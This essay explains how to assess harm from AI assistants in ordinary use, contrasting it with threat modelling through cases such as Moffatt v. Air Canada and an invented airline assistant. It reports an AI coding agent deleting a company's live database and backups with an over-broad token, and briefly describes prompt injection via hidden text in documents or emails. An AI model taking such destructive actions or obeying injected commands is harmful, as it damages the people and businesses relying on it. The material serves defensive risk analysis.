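# Assessing the harm AI systems can do to the public when nobody is attacking them

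## How AI systems harm people in ordinary use

AI assistants answer customers' questions, help office staff with documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. People can lose money, health or time through these systems even when the user and the company both mean well and nobody is attacking the system. *Ordinary use* is use by people with no wish to cause harm, including hurried, confused and unintended uses that a company could have foreseen. A *harm assessment* is a structured study of who could get hurt in ordinary use, how, how often and how badly. Threat modelling, which is better known, is the study of who might attack or abuse a system, how and why.

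### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision about an airfare from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how this kind of harm comes about. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to fly at once, or who "have already travelled", could submit a ticket for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

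That was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the same website, and according to that page the airline did not consider bereavement requests once travel was complete. Moffatt booked the flight out that day for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a flight back for $845.38. Moffatt had also phoned the airline to ask how big the discount would be, and learned that each flight would cost about $380. There is no evidence that they discussed whether the discount could be claimed after travel. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

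Tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that the correct rule was available on the linked page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline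 relied on the terms of its tariff, but this defence failed because it never produced them. Rivers therefore did not decide whether a clear contract term could have protected the airline.

### What the case shows about harm and risk

The chatbot's reply was a *failure*, meaning an output or action that falls short of what the system should do. A failure may hurt nobody. Someone who was merely curious about bereavement fares, for example, could have believed the same reply and lost nothing. The reply resulted from a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard was that the chatbot could give out a refund rule that did not exist. This hazard may have lasted for some time, since the airline was still only talking about an update three months later.

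*Harm* means a real loss to a person or group, such as a loss of money, health, rights, time or reputation. Moffatt mostly lost money, but also lost time to months of correspondence and then a tribunal claim.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the Moffatt case is little help in estimating it. The decision records one traveller's loss of C$650.88, but not how many other bereaved customers got the same reply, how many of them booked because of it, or how many gave up without complaining. Nobody could tell from Moffatt's complaint alone whether only one traveller lost this money, which would be a modest problem for an airline to put right, or whether every bereaved traveller who asked that winter did, which would be a much bigger one.

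The chatbot's output led Moffatt to believe that the discount could come later. Moffatt acted on that belief by making two full-price bookings, and lost money when the airline refused to pay. The loss could have been prevented at any of these steps. If Moffatt had followed the link, the belief might never have formed. If deadlines had come up in the phone call, an employee might have corrected it. If the airline had honoured what its chatbot said, there would still have been a failure and a hazard, but no loss to the customer and only a fairly small cost to the airline.

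The legal test for negligent misrepresentation follows much the same chain. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so led to a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which links the booking to the chatbot's reply. A company that counts its chatbot's wrong answers is measuring only the first step, because the harm also depends on who reads the answers and what they do next.

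*Overreliance* means accepting or acting on an AI output that is wrong or incomplete, whether or not the user is at fault. A customer in Moffatt's position overrelies by this definition, yet Rivers found the reliance reasonable. An assessor who takes the term as an accusation will be tempted to dismiss such cases as the user's own mistake, more or less as Air Canada tried to do.

### What language models change

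The decision does not establish that Air Canada's chatbot used modern AI, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan suggested that it might have been a rule-based program, which matches keywords in a question to prewritten replies. If so, the error may just have been an out-of-date script.

Many newer AI assistants run on a *language model*, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which word comes next. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of "four score and seven", after which the likeliest word is "years". Further training enables the model to hold a conversation, and companies often connect it to their own documents to give it current facts. But it still produces likely text, which can be false. For example, a model could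 say that an airline has a 90-day window for bereavement refunds, because that is a likely policy for an airline to have, even if this airline has no such policy.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, which Rescorla notes anyone can see by repeating a prompt several times. Rescorla adds that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even ones very similar to its training examples. A system may behave properly in testing and misbehave later. If a scripted chatbot gives a false refund rule, an employee can find the rule in the script and correct it for everybody with one edit. A language model has no such script. It might give most customers the right rule and a few the wrong one, and the company would have to search for the customers who were misinformed.

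Readers also can't rely much on tone to spot a wrong answer, because it tends to come in the same fluent, confident prose as a right one. A hospital doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient who was worried by a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The patient hadn't misread the answer but "had trusted something that sounded trustworthy". The doctor also credits the chatbot with getting the patient to look at the results and bring a question to the clinic. A search engine sends people to other sources, while a chatbot just answers, and Rescorla suspects that this makes people readier to treat what they read as authoritative.

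### Four routes to harm

Moffatt's loss began with a false statement, which is the cause of harm most people think of first. AI systems can harm people in at least three other ways, and a company that only checks whether its assistant's answers are true will miss all of them.

**A true answer can leave something out.** In August 2025 the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass posted a video of herself crying in an airport. She had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico, and by her account the answer was no. That is correct, as The Olive Press' *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledged. But Spanish travellers do need an online travel authorisation, the ESTA, which the island's tourism body, Discover Puerto Rico, lists as a requirement for visitors. She and her partner could not board without one.

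Caldass's word is the only evidence of what ChatGPT told her, and accounts differ on how much she lost. NDTV's *Influencer Couple Misses Dream Vacation Flight After Following ChatGPT Advice* reports that she lost the whole holiday. View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa* reports that she was posting from a concert in Puerto Rico the next day, so the harm was probably a missed flight and a miserable afternoon. The case is still useful because a test that marked the answer against her question, which was about visas, would give it full marks, even though she needed to know whether the airline would let her board.

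People can come to harm when they apply a correct answer from an AI system outside its purpose. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who experimented on himself by eliminating table salt. After reading in ChatGPT that bromide can take the place of chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of sodium chloride in his diet for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He then had hallucinations, and staff placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than two hundred times the top of the reference range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

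Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, and the doctors think ChatGPT's answer to the man was probably about something like cleaning. This is partly guesswork, because they never saw the conversation. They believe he used version 3.5 or 4.0, both now old. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which the doctors presume a medical professional would have asked. When Live Science sought comment for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its service terms, which say its products are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But the man was changing his diet and probably did not think of himself as treating a condition.

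**A wrong action by an AI agent.** An *agent* is an AI system that can act through other software, such as by sending emails or editing files. On 24 April 2026, an agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, and used an access token with broad permissions to delete storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. This also deleted the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later helped to recover the data. Much of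 this account relies on a post by the founder, Jer Crane, who had good reason to be angry but was also best placed to know what happened.

An agent can cause harm without anyone believing its output. As Rescorla explains, an agent acts by producing structured text, which the surrounding software carries out. This is the same sort of output as a wrong answer in a chat window, but it goes to a program that does not check whether it sounds right. The disruption at PocketOS also affected its customers, car-rental firms that had not asked the agent for anything.

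### When the user is an employee

Many AI assistants are used by staff rather than the public, for example to help a call-centre worker find a refund rule or a consultant tidy up footnotes. If an employee believes a wrong answer and passes it on, the person harmed may be a customer or third party who never saw the AI. That person has no chance to be wary of a machine's answer, because as far as they know it came from a member of staff.

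Something similar happened to the Australian government in 2025. Its Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which welfare recipients can lose payments for missing their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at Sydney University, found errors in it and alerted the media. Letters the department later released describe the errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five separate pages, but Crawford confirmed that neither existed. The report's summary of a Federal Court case contained errors. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a made-up title and, according to the enquiry sent to the department,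 in support of a point the article does not make.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte staff also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case. The firm confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary in charge, objected that Deloitte had not told her department about AI's role in the mistakes when it apologised for them. She asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, which was A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000.

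Software produced the false references, but Deloitte's staff let them through, and in its letter of apology Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The errors harmed Deloitte and also people who had never used the tool. The department had published a report it could not vouch for, and Crawford was credited with books she had not written. The released letters record no loss to any welfare recipient, though recipients had the most at stake in whether the review was sound. Deloitte maintains that the corrections changed none of its findings. That may well be true, but outsiders would need reliable footnotes to check it.

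## How a harm assessment differs from threat modelling

Many software companies already have people who do threat modelling. If asked whether an AI assistant is safe to release, they will find real problems, but they may well miss the kind of mistake that cost Moffatt C$650.88. Analysing one system with both methods is the easiest way to see why.

### The example assistant

The example assistant belongs to an invented airline, and all facts and figures about it are illustrative. It uses a language model and the airline's policy pages to answer questions about fares, refunds, baggage and travel documents. It handles 200,000 customer conversations a month on the web. Customers who enter a booking reference and surname can also ask about their own booking, or file a refund claim and attach supporting documents such as a death certificate. Call-centre staff use a second version, which can open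 any booking and summarise the documents customers send in. They pass its answers on to callers in their own words.

### Threat modelling, step by step

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the work was thorough enough. These questions would suit a harm assessment just as well, but threat modelling differs in its point of view. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* asks designers to stop thinking about how a product should work and consider how somebody might abuse it.

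The team first lists the system's *assets*, meaning things of value that need protection. The airline's assets include passengers' personal data, the money it pays out in refunds, and the assistant's availability.

The next step in threat modelling is to consider who the *adversaries* are and what they can do. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter of a book on AI security, describes a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000, to a government operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The airline should expect refund fraudsters from the lower levels and can probably ignore the top one.

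The team finds the *entry points* by drawing a diagram of how data moves through the system and marking the *trust boundaries*, where data passes between areas that deserve different levels of trust. The chat box and the staff login are obvious entry points, but the attached documents are easier to overlook. Language models often struggle to distinguish their operator's instructions from other text they process, so an attacker can hide commands in a document, a technique called *prompt injection*. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scammer who hides text in an email instructing an email-summarising assistant to output a malicious link.

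An *attack path* leads from an entry point to an asset. Microsoft advises teams to write down who the attacker is, what conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and what results. For example, a fraudster picks up a discarded boarding pass. The assistant accepts a booking reference and surname as proof of identity, so the fraudster can open the booking and copy the passenger's phone number and travel dates. The fraudster can then ring the passenger and pose as the airline.

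STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced, is the standard checklist for finding such threats. Its name is an acronym for six categories, and the team checks whether each category applies to each element of its diagram.

| STRIDE category | Meaning | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Falsely claiming an identity | A fraudster uses a discarded boarding pass to pose as a passenger |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | An intruder edits a refund rule on the policy pages |
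| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer withdraws a refund claim, later denies it, and the airline has no log |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | A visitor tricks the assistant into revealing another passenger's booking |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Automated chats flood the assistant during a storm |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Hidden text in an attachment makes the staff version open other people's bookings |

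Microsoft recommends STRIDE for beginners, who might otherwise forget whole categories of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that can be found only by thinking like an attacker.

Finally, the team chooses *countermeasures*. The airline could send a one-time code to the passenger's phone before it shows a booking, and limit what the staff version can do while it reads an attachment. Microsoft considers even a partial measure well worth having if it slows attackers down or raises their costs. It recommends several layers of defence because attackers tend to chain weaknesses together.

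### The same assistant in a harm assessment

A harm assessment of an airline's assistant starts with the people who depend on its answers and what they could lose. A bereaved traveller could pay full fare because the assistant wrongly says they can claim the discount later. Staff could turn away a wheelchair user at the airport because the assistant correctly said the airline carries electric wheelchairs but didn't mention that it needs 48 hours' notice. A customer who writes in Polish could get a less accurate answer than one who writes in English. A call-centre worker could repeat a wrong baggage limit from the assistant to a caller.

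STRIDE has no category for any of these harms. When the assistant invents a refund rule, nobody has lied about their identity or gained rights they should not have, and the service is running normally. Nobody has altered the policy pages either, so the case isn't tampering, although a threat modeller might file it there because the customer ends up with false information.

Other findings belong only in the threat model. Hiding commands in a death certificate is a deliberate act, and a fraudulent refund claim costs the airline money but does not necessarily hurt a passenger.

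Disclosure of another passenger's booking belongs in both a harm assessment and a threat model. A fraudster can cause it with a stolen boarding pass, and a call-centre worker can cause it by opening the wrong one of two bookings under the same surname and reading the flight times to the caller. The passenger loses privacy either way, and may be harmed further if the caller is someone they are trying to avoid. But the two causes need separate estimates and separate safeguards. At an illustrative rate of one innocent mix-up per 100,000 web conversations, the web version alone would expose about two bookings a month. A one-time code would stop many fraudsters, but it would not stop an employee from reading out the wrong record.

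A company that assesses only security will take the disclosure far more seriously than the false refund rule. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI flaws that people report to its security team. A flaw rates as critical if an attacker can use prompt injection to extract another user's data without that user doing anything. Problems with content get no severity rating, and the entry for false, misleading or incomplete content covers only content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". An unintentional error about refunds does not fit that description. Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive, and other teams may well handle such errors, but an airline that used this scale for its own assistant would have no category for them.

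### The main differences

| | Threat modelling | Harm assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | Who might attack or abuse the system, and how? | Who could lose something in ordinary use, and how? |
| What it protects | The system's assets, such as data, money and availability | Users, and other people the system affects |
| Source of the event | Someone with a motive | Wrong or incomplete answers, misunderstandings, gaps in the service |
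| Meaning of likelihood | A judgement about an adversary's intent, ability and choice of target | How often the harm happens for a given amount of use |
| Evidence | Past attacks, known weaknesses, attempts to break in | Complaints, conversation records, tests with ordinary questions, studies of users |
| People consulted | Engineers, testers, security analysts, product owners | Many of the same people, plus customers, front-line staff and subject experts |
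| When the work is finished | When every threat has an owner and a planned response, until attackers adapt | When the residual risk is tolerable, until the system or its use changes |

The difference in how likelihood is estimated has the largest practical consequences. In its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, NIST, the US standards institute, says that assessors typically estimate the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and the likelihood of other events from historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. NIST also warns of *threat shifting*, in which attackers respond to safeguards by changing their timing, methods or targets. If the airline secures its web chat, a fraudster may try the phone line instead. A bereaved customer, however, has no reason to reword a question to get around a corrected answer. Last month's error rate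 is therefore a reasonable guide to next month's if the model, the policies and the customers stay much the same.

Security specialists already look beyond attackers. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threats. But it defines a threat as something that does damage through unauthorised access, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service, and an AI assistant can invent a refund rule without any of these happening.

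The two methods also call for different people. Microsoft suggests inviting engineers, product owners, security analysts and skilled software testers to a threat-modelling session. They can judge whether an attack would work, but may not know how a grieving customer would respond to an ambiguous sentence about refunds. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations test generative AI, reports that scholars increasingly want companies to involve end users and domain stakeholders in defining harm. For the airline, involving a few experienced call-centre workers would be a cheap way to start.

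*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that safety work has a natural end, when society tolerates the remaining risk. In its account, security work has no such end because the adversary keeps adapting, so the system's owner has to decide what is good enough. In practice, harm assessment requires a similar decision. Society has no agreed limit on false refund rules per 100,000 airline conversations, so a manager at the airline will have to choose a figure and defend it.

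### Khlaaf's case for keeping them apart

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings, particularly from hostile people, and safety as protecting the surroundings, including human lives, property and the natural environment, from the system. Threat modelling examines threats to a system, so it is the wrong method for assessing harms that an AI system causes. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, could have misled Moffatt even if its security had been perfect.

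Khlaaf would keep threat modelling as part of a larger safety assessment that uses its results, since she treats a threat as one kind of hazard. For the example assistant, the hazard would be that someone other than the passenger can see a booking. Both the fraudster with the boarding pass and the employee with the wrong record open could lead to that. This approach works well for privacy, which Khlaaf names as an area where safety and security overlap.

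Khlaaf is more critical of borrowing security scores. An assessor using DREAD, another Microsoft method, gives 1 to 10 points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds them up (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, *Threat Me Right*, 2025). The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates weaknesses in software. Khlaaf cites earlier writers who found such scores subjective and lacking in academic rigour. She also objects that DREAD and CVSS rate vulnerabilities without examining how the design of the whole system could go wrong. She makes the same complaint about safety methods that study the failure of single components.

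DREAD can underrate harms that involve no attacker. In an illustrative scoring, the boarding-pass attack and the invented refund rule both get 4 for damage and 3 for affected users. The attack works nearly every time, takes no skill and is easy to discover, so it gets 9 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability and 8 for discoverability, for a total of 32 out of 50. The refund error appears only occasionally, gives an attacker nothing to exploit and is hard to notice, so it gets 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 12. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the three categories that measure how convenient a flaw is for an attacker. Being hard to notice lowers the refund error's score, even though an unnoticed error is worse for customers.

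Khlaaf's complaint about subjectivity also applies to her own proposal. She rates each hazard by combining a severity category with a frequency category, from "frequent" to "improbable", but doesn't say how to establish the frequency for an AI system. An assessor who switches from DREAD to her method will still make many judgement calls, though they will at least be about harm.

### Abuse by people close to the victim

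Some harm fits neither a conventional threat model nor an assessment of ordinary use. An abusive partner who lives in the same house and knows the passwords may need no technical skill to do damage with a device that works as its designers intended. Turk and colleagues, computer scientists at Cambridge, built a checklist for such cases called HARMS, which stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance.

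The developers of HARMS used both HARMS and STRIDE to analyse a smart speaker. HARMS highlighted the risk that the speaker could read hateful messages aloud, and that an abuser could register other adults as children to restrict what they can do. STRIDE was better at finding attacks on the hardware, such as disconnecting the microphone's mute button. Both methods found that someone could secretly edit the owner's calendar. Because HARMS's own developers did the comparison, it is more a demonstration than a test, but it is decent support for the advice in *Human HARMS* to use several methods together.

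A team applying HARMS to the example assistant would also consider a former partner who finds a booking reference in a shared email account and uses the chat to learn when the passenger lands. A team thinking only of professional fraudsters could easily miss that person. But a team using HARMS is still looking for a malicious user. It would identify someone who deletes a partner's appointments to make them doubt their memory, but would miss a smart speaker that mishears a request and deletes the wrong appointment.

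### One exercise or two?

In February 2026, Microsoft took a different position from Khlaaf's. Its guidance *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* keeps the name threat modelling but widens its meaning to cover *accidental misuse*, or failures that cause harm without malicious intent. The guidance lists three common patterns. People may overestimate the system's intelligence and treat its output as expert judgement. They may use it in ways it wasn't intended for, or assume safeguards that do not exist. They may also rely on it too much, which Microsoft attributes mostly to designs that make errors hard to spot. Microsoft counts users' safety and trust among the assets to protect, and rejects the usual practice of ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood.

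Testers have also made this change in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from the Microsoft team that tests the company's AI products, describe a framework in which testers may imitate a scammer or an ordinary chatbot user who runs into a failure by accident.

A joint exercise has advantages. The airline would need only one description of its assistant, and would be less likely to treat the exposed booking as two unrelated problems. It could also see how attacks and accidents affect each other. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate safety from security by intent, and count wrong medical advice that a user relies on as a safety problem. But they also show that an attack can make an assistant give harmful advice, and that an unintended flaw can give an attacker a way in.

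Threat modelling risks focusing mostly on attacks. Microsoft's guidance ends with three first steps: map where untrusted data enters the system, set clear limits on what the system must never do, and design ways to detect and respond to failures at scale. The limits and the monitoring could help with accidents, but none of the steps involves finding out who relies on the answers. *AI Threats* is similarly imbalanced. Its worked example for ordinary, non-agentic systems covers poisoned data, stolen models, compromised suppliers and much else, but explains people's overreliance on outputs in a single sentence. That is a fair choice for a book about security, but an airline that followed the example would list overreliance as a threat without knowing how to address it.

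A team's findings also depend on what it has been told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, conclude that the instructions for an adversarial testing exercise implicitly limit which harms it can reveal. The Threat Modeling Manifesto itself warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

Time is also a problem. In its instructions for threat modelling, Microsoft suggests a meeting of at least two hours, with the first mostly for understanding the system and the second for finding threats and countermeasures. The airline could sensibly use the first hour for both assessments. In the second, security staff would look for attacks, while call-centre workers and customers, with a guide, would look for ways that ordinary use goes wrong.

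The two groups should then compare their lists before anyone chooses safeguards, because a fix for one problem can make another worse. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive training against attacks might make a model less accurate or less fair on innocent questions. Similarly, the airline's one-time code blocks the fraudster with the boarding pass, but it also blocks a passenger in a foreign airport with a local SIM card who needs to know whether the connecting flight has left.

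## Describing the system and listing its possible harms

To work out who an assistant might hurt, an assessor needs to know what it does, for whom and with what information. Often no single person knows all of that. At the example airline, the engineers know which policy pages the assistant reads, the call-centre manager knows when staff use it, and possibly nobody knows what happens when a customer writes in Polish. So the assessment begins with a written description of the system, which the team uses to list who could be harmed and how.

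### Step one: write the operating scope

The *operating scope* is the set of users, tasks and conditions for which a system's makers say it should work. Safety engineers call it the operational design domain. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) divides it into intended uses and describes each one by who uses the system, for what purpose and where. Microsoft advises teams to write for a reader who understands AI but knows nothing about the system. The accompanying *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) also has fields for languages, known limitations and how much people check the output before it takes effect.

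An illustrative scope for the airline's assistant could look like this:

| | Web version | Staff version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers, and anyone else who opens the website | Call-centre workers, usually during a call |
| Tasks | Questions about fares, refunds, baggage and travel documents; refund claims | The same questions; summaries of documents that customers send in |
| Languages | British English. It replies in other languages, but nobody has tested those replies | British English |
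| Data sources | Policy pages; the customer's own booking | Policy pages; any booking; attached documents |
| Permitted actions | Files refund claims, but cannot approve them | Opens bookings, but cannot change them |
| Handover to staff | On request, from 8 am to 8 pm | None: the worker decides what to tell the caller |
| Outside the scope | Oxygen, medicines and fitness to fly | The same |

Filling in the table already reveals a problem. Someone whose father dies at ten in the evening can ask the assistant about fares but can't reach a person until morning.

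The team then compares the scope with what people ask. Before release it can use call notes, emails and searches on the airline's website, and after a trial it can read the conversations. Suppose staff read 1,000 randomly chosen trial conversations and find 46 in languages other than English, 31 about somebody else's journey and 7 about oxygen, medicines or fitness to fly. If the system handles 200,000 conversations a month, those would correspond to about 9,200, 6,200 and 1,400 a month. The last figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven conversations, and the true number could plausibly be from 600 to 2,900. A kind of question that never appears in the sample could still come up several hundred times a month.

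For every such group, the team must either widen the scope and test the new questions, or make the assistant recognise those questions and pass them to staff. The bromide case suggests that excluding them in the terms of service achieves little.

Microsoft calls these *unsupported uses*, meaning uses that a team could reasonably foresee but did not design or evaluate the system for. Its guide describes a hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds. Staff might also use the predictions to turn patients away, and insurers might use them to refuse claims. Microsoft tells teams to review the assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release. An airline that edits its refund rules every few weeks should also check the scope whenever the policy pages or the model change substantially.

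### Step two: list everyone affected

Microsoft has a method called *harms modelling* for working out who a technology could hurt and how. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* sorts *stakeholders*, the people with something at stake, into four groups:

- **Project sponsors** are the backers, owners and decision-makers.
- **Technology builders** are the designers, developers and project managers.
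- **Direct and indirect stakeholders** are the people the system significantly affects, from its users to bystanders and even future generations.
- **Marginalised populations** include children, older adults, ethnic minorities and others who may suffer unusual or disproportionate effects.

The team considers what the people in each group value, how they should benefit, and how the technology could harm them. Almost everyone the airline could hurt falls into the third group, and a disabled passenger belongs in both the third and the fourth. Microsoft's 2022 guide is more useful here because its ten prompts are narrower. They cover, among others, people who use the system, people it makes predictions or recommendations about, people who oversee it, relatives and other associates, and bystanders. Microsoft suggests finding at least one stakeholder for each prompt, even if the prompt seems irrelevant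 at first.

At the airline, the prompts should bring up many people who never open the chat assistant. Callers hear its answers from staff. A grandmother travels on a ticket that her grandson booked after asking the assistant about her wheelchair. Check-in workers have to tell passengers that the assistant was wrong, and get shouted at for it. If staff have to unload a forbidden item, everyone else on the flight waits.

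It also helps to split groups that the same mistake would affect differently. In Microsoft's hospital example, the team lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately, because in emergencies staff may be under more stress and the predictions may be less accurate. The airline could separate people flying to a funeral tomorrow from people planning a holiday in August. Both might be told the same wrong refund rule, but the holidaymakers have months to discover the mistake.

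### Filling in Microsoft's sentence templates

Microsoft provides four sentence templates for turning a stakeholder into a possible harm. In the intended-use template, somebody uses a feature for its purpose and a stakeholder suffers a harm. In the unintended-use template, a user tries the feature on something else. The system-error template covers a feature that fails to work properly, and the misuse template covers a malicious person who uses a feature to harm someone. The airline would leave misuse to its threat model and fill in the others:

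| Template | Possible entry for the example assistant |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If customers used the web chat for routine questions and the airline cut its phone staff as a result, then a passenger who does not go online could wait an hour to change a flight and miss it. |
| Unintended use | If a passenger tried to use the baggage answers to find out about carrying medical oxygen, then that passenger could arrive with a forbidden cylinder and have to abandon the trip. |
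| System error | If the staff version failed to give the current baggage limit when a call-centre worker looked it up, then the caller could hear the wrong limit and pay for an extra bag at the airport. |

The intended-use entry is the easiest to overlook because this harm can occur even if every answer in the chat is perfect. The person harmed is someone who depended on the service the assistant replaced.

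The oxygen entry shows why the scope has to come first. Suppose the airline bans passengers' own oxygen cylinders but accepts battery-powered oxygen concentrators with three days' notice. Both rules are on a medical page that the assistant does not read. It does read the baggage page, which allows any bag under 10 kilograms that fits beneath a seat. A passenger asks whether a small oxygen cylinder can go in hand luggage, and the assistant answers yes, based on the weight limit. At the airport, staff take the cylinder away. The passenger could miss the flight or, if nobody realises how much they need the oxygen, board without it and become seriously ill. An engineer reading the logs might see only a question about hand luggage.

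In the phone entry, the error passes through a worker who may be hurrying to finish the call. The caller has no link to click and no written answer to show the airline afterwards. The airline might not be able to match the complaint to the assistant's output, because the worker put the rule in their own words.

An entry can follow a template and still not be useful. For example, "If the assistant was used for refunds, then a customer could experience financial loss" leaves out what the assistant said and what the customer did next. The team should add both to every entry, even if only briefly, before analyzing causes more fully.

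### Harm taxonomies

A team that relies only on its own imagination tends to list the harms it already worries about. A *taxonomy*, or organised set of categories, can help it find others. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, summarise a widely cited one by Shelby and colleagues, which has five groups. *Allocative* harms deprive people of money, opportunities or services. *Quality-of-service* harms arise when a system works worse for some people because of who they are. *Interpersonal* harms include loss of privacy or control, *representational* harms include stereotyping, and *social system* harms affect society at large. Going through these groups, the airline would probably notice that a customer who writes in Polish may get worse answers and also have to spend longer checking them.

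Taxonomies also have gaps. Microsoft's *Types of harm* has dozens of entries and covers overreliance in several places, with examples such as a healthcare agent that misdiagnoses an illness and causes unnecessary treatment. Yet Moffatt's loss fits none of its four entries under economic loss, which are credit discrimination, differential pricing, economic exploitation and the devaluation of people's expertise. The misinformation entry covers fake information disguised as credible, and its example is synthetic speech that sways an election. An airline could work through the whole list and never consider a customer who overpays because of an unintentional error. Microsoft tells teams to add their own categories, and an airline should first add one for this kind of loss.

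CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tangible harm, which is observable and verifiable, from intangible harm, which cannot be directly observed or has no physical effect. The distinction is useful for checking a finished list because tangible harm, as CSET notes, is easier to detect. A team that lists only what it can measure will leave out the distress of explaining a death to a chatbot three times, which, unlike a lost fare, leaves no receipt.

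### Asking people who could be affected

Passengers and call-centre workers know things that no taxonomy contains, such as how people behave when a flight leaves in two hours. But they also miss things. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios based on real incidents to illustrate 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts checked which failure each scenario showed. In one scenario, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and wants nut-free recipes.

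Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as false statements, but often unaware of problems that began earlier, such as in how developers collect data. Passengers could therefore help the airline identify confusing answers, but they are unlikely to suggest that the assistant might be using last year's policy page. Participants came up with a wide variety of risks when they had a concrete situation to think about, which is a good reason to show passengers a sample conversation, for example about oxygen, instead of asking what worries them about AI.

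The survey also doesn't establish how common any harm is. Neither does earlier work on chatbot users by Tolsdorf and colleagues. According to the Carnegie Mellon researchers, that work found that people thought most risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful outputs and misinformation. But people may consider a risk unlikely because they can't notice it.

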